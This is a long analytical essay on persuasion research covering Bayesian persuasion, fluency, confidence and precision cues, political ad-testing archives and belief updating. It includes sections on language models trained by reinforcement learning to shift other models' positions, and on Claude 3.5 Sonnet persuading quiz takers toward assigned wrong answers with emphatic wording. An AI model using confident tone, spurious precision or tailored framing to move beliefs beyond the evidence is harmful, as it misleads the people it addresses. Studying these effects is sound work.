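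Suppose investors think a fund manager has a 30% chance of being skilled. Her fund trailed the market for five years and then beat it for five. In truth, each year was a coin toss, so that exact sequence had a probability of 1 in 1,024. The manager claims that skilled managers always spend five years building a portfolio and then win every year, while unskilled ones never produce such a record. Her story gives the record a 30% probability, because it makes the record certain if she is skilled and impossible if she is not. The record is about 300 times more likely under her story than under the truth, so investors adopt the story and conclude that she is certainly skilled.

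Fit also limits what a persuader can achieve. By Bayes' rule, a model that raises a belief from 0.3 to a higher figure can give the data a probability of at most 0.3 divided by that figure. If the true model had given the record a probability of 0.4, no story that fitted at least as well could have raised confidence in the manager above 75%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore find that people who have heard the true explanation are most vulnerable to persuasion when it fits poorly, which tends to happen when the data are noisy. Competition pushes persuaders towards models that fit too well to change beliefs much, so the data tend to have little effect. A persuader facing several people does better by sending each a private, tailored message.

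The investors reason correctly once they accept the story, but they make a mistake earlier, when they give the manager credit for explaining a record she had already seen. She could have invented an equally good story for any of the other 1,023 possible records, and an investor who considered this would be far less impressed. Her pitch might well pass a logical check, because the returns are accurate and the conclusion follows from the premise. To reject it, the checker would have to test the premise about skilled managers against other funds.

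An audience may still benefit from such persuasion overall. In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect on the receiver's payoff into an information component and a framing component. The information component is what she would gain by switching from her default model to the true one. The framing component is the further change from adopting the persuader's model instead of the true one. It cannot be positive on average, because she cannot make better decisions with any other model than with the true one. But if her default model was bad enough, she could still be better off with the persuader's slanted account.

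### Language models as sender and audience

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Bayesian persuasion as a framework for measuring and training persuasive language models. One model argues for a claim taken from a collection of human arguments, and another chooses among seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader is scored by the change in the other model's position. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the audience, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points on average with one message and 1.27 points with three rounds of exchange.

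Cheng and You also trained a much smaller model by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples, rewarding it for moving the same audience. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two audience models it had not trained against. With proximal policy optimization, one of the two training algorithms they tried, its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 on Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 on Qwen2.5-7B. They infer that the trained model had not simply learned to exploit one audience model's architecture. That seems right, but exploiting a weakness common to all three audience models could produce the same result.

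It is less clear whether these gains came from good use of information. When a language model classified the messages, the most common categories were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact, which Cheng and You describe as mostly informational. But credibility is also the textbook example of a peripheral cue. Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 of the exchanges, and the reviewers generally thought the direction and size of the audience model's changes in position were reasonable. These were judgments of plausibility, and reviewers who shared a bias with the model might not have noticed it.

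The size of the gains makes me doubt that the audience was close to rational in the sense the theory requires. If a rational receiver with accurate priors picks the position nearest to its average estimate, a sender can gain at most one point from the rounding to seven positions. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than that on average in three rounds, and it moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points with a single message. The receiving models may have learned relevant facts that their priors lacked, or used a different rule for choosing a position, so the figures don't prove a bias. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. Their experiment is better evidence that training on belief shift works than that it works by informing the receiver.

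### Why selective truth is hard to classify

The prosecutor can gain without exploiting a bias, since the judge would convict the same people even if he explained his whole strategy to her. The fund manager does rely on a bias, because her story stops persuading investors once they consider how she arrived at it. Whether selective truth exploits a bias depends on the reader. A favorable drug trial is relevant evidence, and a reader who asks how many other trials the company ran can weigh it correctly, while one who doesn't ask will overrate it. Both read the same words, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it exploits a bias.

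An experimenter could tell half the readers how many trials the company had run and see whether they were less persuaded. A drop alone would not show that the other readers had neglected the selection, because they might have had no way of knowing the number of trials. The experimenter would also have to ask those other readers how many trials they thought the company had run. If they guessed about 20 but were as persuaded as they would have been had the company run only one, they had neglected the selection. A logical check would need a list of every trial the company could have shown to catch such an advertisement.

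## Experiments on single features: easy reading, confident tone and precise numbers

Selective truth is hard to classify because the facts a sender leaves out bear on the conclusion. Style is easier to study because an experimenter can change the color of the text or the number of digits in a figure without changing the claim. Psychologists have tested ease of reading, confidence and numerical precision in this way. Many of their experiments measured something narrower than attitude change, such as whether people called a statement true or which adviser they chose, so they provide only indirect evidence about persuasive messages.

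### Easy reading, repetition and rhyme

The founding experiment on fluency, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), used statements without supporting arguments. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Half the claims were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read claims true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

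The color of a sentence has no bearing on where a city is, so this is about as clear an example of non-rational influence as an experiment can produce. The effect was small, with a standardized difference (d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.13. At that size, a randomly chosen judgment from the easy-to-read condition would be more favorable than one from the hard-to-read condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if color made no difference. Parks and Toth (2006) later found an effect of nearly the same size.

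Repetition works better. People process a statement more easily when they have encountered it before, and if they don't remember encountering it, they tend to take that ease as a sign that it is true. This well-established effect averaged d = 0.49 in a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), which raises the 54% to about 64%. Trusting familiar claims may be sensible in everyday life, where people probably repeat true claims more often than false ones. But an experimenter decides which claims to repeat, and a writer can do the same within a single message by restating its conclusion.

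Rhyme may have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor their participants knew, according to *The American Scholar*'s *If It Talks Like the Truth*. They made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" ended in "riches" instead. Their paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), reports that people judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic form from its content.

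The evidence for rhyme is thinner than the evidence for repetition, and aphorisms are unusual claims because hardly anyone has data on them. An earlier paper by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) suggests that people use little evidence to judge them. American students rate the familiar saying "opposites attract" as more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence with the same meaning, even though another familiar saying, "birds of a feather flock together", contradicts it.

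Simplifying a sentence, unlike changing its color, may also make the argument easier to follow. That may be part of the reason simple headlines tend to attract more clicks. The color experiment avoids this complication by keeping the wording the same, but as a result it can't measure how much an easy style contributes to a real argument.

### Confident advisers

Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that when he gave stocks a 70% chance of rising, about 70% of them did. The other gave more extreme estimates than his results justified. According to Wake Forest University, the advisers assessed 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students said they would rather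 hire the overconfident one. His confidence also made students think he knew more and, in the third experiment, affected how many correct calls they believed he had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues soon found a limit to it. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The paper, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), concludes that people judge whether a source's confidence fits its accuracy. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they get evidence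 of how well it matches accuracy.

These results are compatible if they depend on whether people find out about the errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with 377 participants, most of them students, who estimated strangers' weights from photographs, received advice from a fictional adviser, and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure, and hesitant ones about 30%. The researchers measured persuasion as how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between it and their own first estimate.

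Participants who never learned whether the advice was right moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% towards a hesitant one. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference. When participants received free feedback after each photograph, the figures were 72% and 63%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. A third group, who could buy feedback with a lottery ticket, again moved further towards confident advisers (77%) than hesitant ones (54%). They also bought feedback less often for confident advisers (0.63 times out of a possible five) than for hesitant ones (1.58 times).

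The gap without feedback is far larger than the effect of colored text, but not all of it is bias. An adviser who is 95% sure of a figure deserves more weight than one who is 30% sure, if both are honest, and participants had no particular reason to doubt their honesty. The experiment shows that people take stated confidence at face value when they cannot check it.

Most tests of persuasive messages resemble the condition without feedback. A person reads a message, answers a question about the topic and leaves, usually before learning whether the message was right. The score therefore counts what the sender gains by sounding sure but not the credibility the sender may lose later. A test that followed the same readers through many messages from one sender, and let them discover the errors, might select for a more cautious tone.

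The effect of a confident tone also depends on the audience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself suggests high certainty. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. A search for persuasive messages that relied on such readers' ratings could therefore settle on adding expressions of doubt for effect. If those doubts did not match the evidence, they would sway readers through tone just as "definitely" does.

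### Precise numbers

Extra digits can signal confidence without any confident words. In an experiment by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. They thought that people who gave precise answers were more confident than those who gave round ones. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" as examples. It adds that 163 people then played a price-guessing game, in which they saw suggestions such as $60 or $63 and chose whom to rely on in later rounds. They preferred those who had made more precise suggestions.

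Precision also affects bargaining. In *Precise offers are potent anchors*, Mason, Lee and colleagues asked 280 people to imagine haggling with a shopkeeper over jewelry. Their counteroffers differed from the price they heard by an average of $9.54 when it was a round $20, and by $8.17 when it was $19 or $21. Three more imagined negotiations, over coffee, a restaurant contract and a textbook, showed the same pattern.

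In a live version, pairs of people negotiated over a car, and the researchers told about half of the buyers who made the first offer to name a precise figure. Sellers countered $3,197 above the precise offers and $4,235 above the round ones (d = 0.57). But the final prices were $12,932 after precise offers and $13,022 after round ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers told to be precise also opened about $600 higher, so the instruction changed the size of the offer as well as its precision.

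Researchers have repeated the bargaining result many times. *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, counts 49 studies in which precise offers were stronger anchors, almost all of which used amateur negotiators. In five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs, the amateurs yielded more as the opening offer became more precise. Experts did so only up to a point, beyond which they took the extra digits as a sign of incompetence, unless the other side gave a rationale that made the precision seem competent.

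Precision is still informative, because people who know more do give more exact figures. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tend to be more accurate, and that the number of figures adds information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence. Readers also seem able to discount precision. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that it stops influencing people who doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* makes a similar exception for precision that seems unwarranted.

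In the three studies in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* (2021), people who knew that negotiators use precise offers strategically were no less affected by them. This may be because they had no reason to think that this particular seller was using the tactic.

A logical check would catch an invented digit, but it might accept one that is correctly calculated and still meaningless. For example, dividing GiveWell's estimates for mosquito nets gives 941.2 nets per life saved, but nobody knows the true figure to within a single net. To reject "941.2", a checker has to ask whether the number's precision fits the uncertainty behind it. A checker has to make the same comparison to reject an unwarranted "certainly" in a forecast.

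### How a cue loses its value

Suppose half the claims a reader sees are correct, and writers state 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones confidently and hedge the rest. Out of 100 claims, 40 are correct and confident, and 20 are incorrect and confident. A confident tone should therefore raise the reader's belief in a claim from 50% to 40/60, or 67%. Only 10 of the 40 hedged claims are correct, so a hedge should lower her belief to 25%. Her average belief over all 100 claims is still 50%.

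Now suppose that every writer tests messages and learns to sound confident all the time. Confidence no longer separates correct claims from incorrect ones, so the reader should stay at 50%. If she keeps her old habit, she moves to 67% on every claim, and her average belief is 17 points too high.

A confident tone gradually becomes a less reliable cue as optimized writing spreads. If optimizers who are always confident, and right half the time, write a tenth of the claims, readers should still give a confident claim a 64% chance of being true. That falls to 56% when optimizers write half the claims and 51% when they write nine tenths. Early optimizers gain most, because rewriting a hedged claim confidently raises the reader's belief in it from 25% to 67%, but the cue becomes less useful to everyone. Human advisers may already do some of this. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting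 that advisers sometimes knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit.

If a checker removed every incorrect claim from the example, all the remaining claims would be correct, and a reader who was 67% confident in them would believe them too little. But many persuasive messages argue for forecasts or policies that no checker can verify in advance, and a confident tone can still raise belief in those more than the evidence warrants.

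Readers can unlearn a cue if someone shows them that it misleads. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easy processing with false statements. The participants then judged easily processed statements less true, whereas people usually judge them more true. This reversal was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color contrast. Players in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game could also learn from experience.

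### Confident wording in a language model's arguments

The older experiments used fictional advisers and witnesses, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations. Its preregistered experiment had 1,242 participants in the United States. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a human or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried, by live chat, to persuade them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned £10 bonuses.

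Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% to 35.4%) than for correct ones (88.6% to 85.1%), although there was little room for improvement on correct answers.

The researchers then looked for features of the chats that could explain Claude's lead. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express an extreme. Claude's density of maximizers was 0.15 units higher on the paper's measure, and each extra unit was associated with about 10 more points of compliance. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.5 points, about a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point lead. The estimate held when the analysis also included message length, hedges, milder intensifiers and emotional tone.

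Claude also hedged less than the humans did, but neither hedging nor milder intensifiers such as "deeply" predicted compliance. Liu and colleagues write that emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion, although in their detailed results positive wording went with more compliance. Claude's wording was no more positive than the humans', so emotional tone could not account for its lead.

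Easy reading does not explain the lead either. By a standard readability formula, Claude's chats required about eight years of schooling, while the human persuaders' chats required three and a half. Claude also wrote more, with 70 words per chat compared with 14 for the humans. The extra length may have helped, but the estimate of its effect was too uncertain to tell. Longer messages also usually contain more claims, and the number of claims could itself be a cue. Difficult words might have suggested expertise, so readers could be impressed by prose that is harder to read.

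None of this proves that maximizers persuaded anyone, because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not assign the words at random. Claude may have written "absolutely" more often when it had a better argument, or the word may have appeared alongside some other persuasive feature that nobody measured. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers even more often than Claude did, yet its overall compliance rate was not significantly higher than that of the human persuaders from the first experiment. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to give different quiz takers the same argument with and without the emphatic words.

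Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also faded. It was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later one, mostly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. That fits the finding that confidence stops helping when people notice errors, though Claude's repetitive phrasing may also have put people off.

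### Small effects in a large search

A language model can use these levers very easily. A person who bluffs risks embarrassment, and an expert usually has to do some work before giving an exact figure. A model can write the same argument in ten different tones within seconds, and it can add "definitely" or a decimal place without any evidence for it. Finding a better reason may take research, and there may not be one. A model's drafts could therefore differ mainly in style, and in that case selection mostly finds levers. But human raters tend to prefer assertive answers, so training on their ratings may already have given every draft a confident tone.

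Most of the effects are small. Repetition and unchecked confidence have larger effects, but the confidence experiment compared very sure advisers with very unsure ones, and most edits to a message would change its confidence much less than that.

A stylistic feature with a small effect can still appear in most winning messages. Suppose half of 90 drafts contain a feature that raises attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations, the content of the drafts varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale, and 100 people read each draft. The winner will contain the feature about four times in five, but the feature will account for only about a tenth of the winner's real advantage over the average draft, with content accounting for the rest. Counting how often confident words or exact figures appear in winning messages would therefore greatly exaggerate their contribution.

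A developer who trains a reward model on all 90 results could make more use of the same feature. The average of the 45 drafts with the feature would exceed the average of the other 45 by 0.13, nearly three times the standard error of about 0.047. The reward model could learn from that difference to score messages with the feature higher, and reinforcement learning could then put the feature in every message.

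## Archives of tested messages: do emotional appeals beat informational ones?

An optimizer usually chooses among finished messages that differ in subject, speaker, mood and evidence all at once, rather than by only a word or a digit. Several research teams have tested large sets of such messages on randomly assigned groups of people, and their results show what options an optimizer would have had. If emotional messages regularly beat informative ones in these tests, a campaign that kept the best scorers would become more emotional, whether or not anyone intended it.

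### The campaigns' own tests

The largest set of tested messages comes from American elections. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 617 video advertisements that 51 campaigns tested on about 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Every advertisement supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. The campaigns ran the tests through Swayable, a company that sells such experiments. Swayable gave the researchers all 146 experiments that met their criteria, so no campaign could withhold its unsuccessful advertisements.

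In each experiment, some people watched a campaign's advertisement and others watched an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favorably they felt towards one. The researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale and took the difference between the two groups as the advertisement's effect.

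The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual advertisements had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. (The article gives 1.5 for 2018, but the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct it to 1.4.) These standard deviations exclude chance variation between samples, which would make the best advertisements look better than they are.

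The standard deviation was therefore about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average was about 50% more persuasive than the average one. The estimate for the 2020 races below the presidency is imprecise, and those advertisements may have differed little from one another in persuasiveness.

### Anger, enthusiasm and facts

Student coders rated each advertisement for features that academics or campaign staff believed to be persuasive. For emotion, they rated whether the advertisement tried to make viewers angry and whether it tried to make them enthusiastic. For information, they looked for facts about a candidate's background and facts about policy, and rated whether the facts were specific, whether they were new, and whether the advertisement cited a source.

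The table gives the results for vote choice from Hewitt and colleagues' *Online Appendix*. Each figure is the difference in effect, in points, between advertisements with a feature and those without it, with the standard error in parentheses. The estimates for facts adjust for whether the advertisement was mainly about candidates or issues.

| Elections | Anger | Enthusiasm | Facts about a candidate | Facts about policy |
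|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.3 (1.2) | 1.4 (0.9) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.3) | 1.0 (0.4) | −0.2 (0.4) |
| 2020, presidential | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) | −0.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.2) |
| Combined | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) |

In the combined row, anger did as well as policy facts, and enthusiasm did as well as facts about a candidate. None of the four figures differs clearly from zero. The combined estimates weight more precise results more heavily, so they mostly reflect the presidential race.

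In 2018, angry advertisements beat the others by 3 points, in a year when the average effect was 2.3. But angry advertisements also differed from the rest in other ways, and when Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 15 features together, anger's advantage fell to 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.2. Advertisements that focused on issues, or that asked outright for a vote, kept advantages of 2 points or more. Anger also made no clear difference to how favorably people felt towards the candidates that year. Even so, a campaign that tested its advertisements that autumn might well have concluded that anger wins votes.

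Citing a source did not help in any of the three sets, and in 2018, advertisements that cited a source for their facts did about a point worse on favorability. In Schwitzgebel's contest, citing studies made no detectable difference to how well the charity texts did.

### A different winning style each time

Hewitt and colleagues write that "the unifying theme of the results is inconsistency". In 2018, advertisements that mainly discussed issues raised favorability by 2.5 points more than other advertisements did, but in the 2020 races below the presidency they raised it by 1.0 point less. Asking explicitly for a vote was associated with a gain of 1.1 points in 2018 and a loss of 1.1 points in those 2020 races.

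The researchers ran 166 tests across 30 features, two outcomes and up to three sets of elections, and 33 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about eight. The tests overlap heavily, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that style mattered within an election and that the style that worked kept changing.

Together, the 15 features explained from 0% to 39% of the variation between advertisements for vote choice and from 12% to 34% for favorability, by the corrected figures. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful share. Explaining a third of the variation would still be useful to a campaign that has to choose an advertisement this month. A reward model trained on one election's tests could probably learn to predict some of that variation, but what it learned would be wrong for the next election.

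One feature, "pushiness," did predict success. Coders rated how aggressively and explicitly the 2020 advertisements told viewers what to think or do, and the pushier ones raised favorability more in both sets of 2020 elections. The link to vote choice was clear only in the presidential race. Pushiness is the closest thing on the list to a non-rational means of persuasion, since insisting on a conclusion does not support it, but it may just make an advertisement's point easier to grasp. The coders also agreed poorly about which advertisements were pushy, with a reliability of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

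### Facts help where voters know little

The results for facts varied roughly as one would expect if viewers were learning something. Facts about a candidate were associated with larger effects in 2018 and in the 2020 races below the presidency, where many voters knew little about the candidates. They made no difference in the presidential race, where nearly every voter already had a view of Donald Trump. The gap between the two sets of 2020 races was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

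Other research supports this. In *When information about candidates persuades voters*, the podcast host Matt Grossmann says a study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that voters learn from campaign messages and are willing to change their votes in response.

On this reading, a fact persuades people who do not already know it, so the same kind of advertisement should succeed in one race and fail in another. A rational audience would respond this way. But the explanation came after the results, and it fits anger almost as well, because anger's advantage was also largest in 2018 and smallest in the presidential race. The data cannot show whether angry advertisements work by telling viewers something new about an opponent or by stirring up feelings about someone they have no settled opinion of.

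Although the advertisements were short, they could include one kind of appeal without giving up the other. In the 2020 presidential advertisements, anger had a correlation of −0.02 with policy facts and 0.16 with facts about a candidate. The other two sets look similar. Angry advertisements were about as likely as calm ones to contain facts, so a campaign that selected for anger would not have lost much information, at least by the coders' count.

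### Arguments, attacks and flu shots

Other collections of tested messages use different categories, and none supports a general advantage for emotion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small for both attack and promotional advertisements, for candidates and outside groups, in primaries and general elections, and among viewers of different parties. Coppock wrote in Cosmos magazine that "positive ads work no better than attack ads". An older review by Lau and colleagues, which Hewitt and colleagues cite, covered 111 experimental and observational findings and found no average effect of negative advertising on vote choice.

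These studies count against the common belief that negativity wins votes, but they provide little evidence about whether emotional appeals beat informational ones. An attack can be informational, consisting entirely of an opponent's voting record, and a promotional advertisement can be emotional, consisting of a flag and some music.

Policy arguments allow a closer comparison because an experimenter can write the same case in several rhetorical styles. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) compared types of argument across many policy issues and varied the rhetorical features separately, which isn't possible with campaigns' own advertisements. They found it very difficult to identify strategies that were consistently more persuasive, and concluded that rhetorical structure predicts an argument's persuasiveness only to a limited extent. This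 design should have been well suited to detecting a large, general advantage for emotional appeals if one existed.

Outside politics, Milkman and colleagues (2022) ran a megastudy, an experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome at once. They tested 22 messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine and measured whether people got one, which is a more demanding measure than a survey answer. According to Hewitt and colleagues, all 22 messages raised vaccination, by between 1 and 3 percentage points. The best message appears to have had about three times the effect of the worst, although some of the spread in the estimates is due to chance.

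O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 30 meta-analyses of different ways to vary a message. They concluded that the effect of a given choice "varies considerably from one application to another". Druckman's review of political persuasion also describes a fragmented field with "few generalizable findings". The inconsistency in the campaign archive therefore extends beyond American elections and one company's tests.

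### Who can pick the winner?

Testing is valuable if nobody can predict which message will persuade. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make each advertisement, $2.50 for each person in a test, and $200 in airtime for each vote it gains. The campaign did best by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements.

A campaign with $5 million would gain 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it, an increase of 61%. For a campaign with $1 million, testing would add about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 gained without it, an increase of 32%. Richer campaigns benefit more because they can afford more testing and then show the winning advertisement to more people.

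These gains depend on an untested assumption. The simulation treats effects in surveys as about 100 times as large as effects on actual votes, and assumes that the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues point out that some advertisements might have strong immediate effects that fade quickly, while the effects of others last. If emotional effects fade sooner than factual ones, a campaign that relies on immediate answers will choose too many emotional advertisements. Policy advertisements that did better than others in one survey also tended to do better six months later, but the second test showed the advertisements again, so this shows only that their immediate effects were stable.

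Professional judgment is a poor substitute for testing. Political practitioners did barely better than chance when Broockman and colleagues (2024) asked them to predict which campaign messages would persuade people. Many of the features in the Swayable analysis, including pushiness, production quality and the explicit request for a vote, also came from practitioners. Most of these features failed to predict success from one election to the next.

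Consultants had already approved the advertisements in the archive, but they could not have selected strongly for persuasion because they can hardly tell a persuasive message from a weak one. Their preferences may have narrowed the range of styles, but the advertisements they approved were probably about as persuasive as the ones they rejected. This matters when comparing optimized messages with ordinary ones, because strong earlier selection could have left little room for further optimization.

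### How much inconsistency counts against a lean towards emotion

Cognitive biases are supposed to be lasting features of how people think. If anger or enthusiasm persuaded viewers by getting around their judgment, it should have done so in both 2018 and 2020, and in races for governor as well as president. Selecting for persuasion would then have favored the same kinds of message every time. In the archive, it would have favored anger and issues in one year and facts about candidates in another. This is evidence against the idea that optimization systematically favors emotion, and it comes from the messages that campaigns actually choose between.

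This is weaker evidence about cognitive biases in general. The coders' categories do not separate reasons from levers. A rating of "anger" covers both an advertisement that reports a genuine scandal and one that plays ominous music over an unflattering photograph. "Policy facts" covers both a decisive figure and a cherry-picked one. The coders did not rate fear, though Brader (2005) found it more likely than enthusiasm to affect vote choice. Most of the differences between advertisements remain unexplained, and they could come from good arguments or from tricks too specific to have their own category.

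The ratings were also imprecise. According to the appendix, anger in 2020 had a reliability below 0.5, while enthusiasm was above 0.75. Random rating errors make the estimated difference smaller than the true one, by roughly half at a reliability of 0.5.

Even if the ratings had been perfect, the archive could have missed an advantage for anger large enough to matter. In the presidential race, anger trailed policy facts by 0.3 points. From the standard errors in the table, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0.85 points in favor of facts to about 0.25 points in favor of anger. The true effects of the presidential advertisements had a standard deviation of only about 0.34 points, so a 0.25-point advantage for anger would be about three quarters of a standard deviation.

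The choice of metric also matters. Hewitt and colleagues left out advertisements that aimed only to raise turnout. Some political scientists think facts are what change people's minds and emotions are what get them to act, and Brader found that advertisements that stirred enthusiasm increased political participation. Emotional appeals might therefore win more regularly when campaigns select messages for turnout, donations or clicks than they do in tests of vote choice.

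Finally, the campaigns did not search very hard. The archive contains about four advertisements per experiment, and the best of four is on average only about one standard deviation above the mean. Even the simulated $5 million campaign finds an advertisement only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, roughly what picking the best of 12 without error would give.

A slight advantage that hardly shows in a search of this size would become obvious in a larger one. Suppose half of ads are angry, anger adds the 0.2 points estimated for the presidential race, and tests measure effects without error. The best of four ads would be angry about 65% of the time, which a campaign could easily mistake for chance after a handful of tests. The best of 90 would be angry more than 80% of the time.

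## Experiments on belief updating: do people move on evidence?

The advertising archives are evidence against a general advantage for emotional messages, but they don't show what viewers were responding to. Experiments on belief updating address that more directly, and they are the most serious challenge to the claim that optimization exploits biases. Most people who read an argument or a fact shift their views slightly towards it, whatever they believed before. If they do so because they weigh what they read, optimizing messages for persuasion should mostly select informative ones.

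### The same movement on both sides

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, draws on 23 survey experiments on American political opinion. In a typical experiment, some people receive information about a policy, a control group does not, and the researcher compares the effect across groups that disagree. Coppock repeatedly finds parallel updating, meaning that opposed groups move in the same direction by about the same amount. The effects are small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation for an opinion piece or a video advertisement. Between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. In the one experiment that also had a 30-day follow-up, the effect had not faded further since day 10.

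One experiment used a newspaper column in which Senator Rand Paul, then a Republican presidential hopeful, proposed a flat tax of 14.5%. Readers and a control group then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the column raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised Republicans' support by 0.52 points and Democrats' by 0.29, although the estimate for Democrats is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After ten days, the Republican online workers retained 80% of the effect and the Democratic ones 58%, while the professionals retained less than half.

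These shifts are only loosely parallel, since the Republican online workers moved twice as far as the Democrats. Coppock concedes that the strict version of his hypothesis, in which information affects everyone identically, is easy to refute. He defends a weaker version, in which information doesn't move groups in opposite directions. Paul's party may explain the gap. If his argument moved both groups equally, and his party label added as much support among Republicans as it removed among Democrats, then the argument raised support by about 0.84 points in both groups, and the label raised it by about 0.30 among Republicans and lowered it by the same amount among Democrats.

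Coppock excludes what he calls group cues, such as party labels, from his hypothesis. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. His finding therefore covers only part of what a message can contain. A campaign that tested messages on its own supporters might well find that a party label persuaded them more than any argument did.

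### The missing backlash

Coppock mainly argues against motivated reasoning, the theory that people distort new information to protect conclusions they already favor. The theory's most extreme prediction is backlash, where contrary evidence makes people more sure of their original view. In a famous experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010), conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

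Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and none triggered backlash. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found none in three large experiments, even under conditions that theory suggested would favor it. Coppock suspects that proponents of the backlash theory confused disliking a message with resisting it. People often dislike a message that contradicts their views but still move towards its position.

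Group loyalty still affects how much people change their beliefs. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that they were not discarding decades of research on motivated reasoning, and that their participants were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

The absence of backlash removes one reason to expect that evidence won't persuade people. It has little bearing on whether a confident tone or an invented statistic would persuade them, because those could also move people in the intended direction.

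### What parallel lines leave open

Suppose a skeptic gives a policy a 30% chance of working and a supporter gives it 70%. Both consider a new finding 1.5 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should rise to 39% and the supporter to 78%. These similar shifts, of 9 and 8 points, are called parallel updating, and neither person has made a mistake. But parallel updating alone doesn't show that people responded to evidence, because a slogan that raised everyone's belief by 8 or 9 points without giving them a good reason would produce the same pattern.

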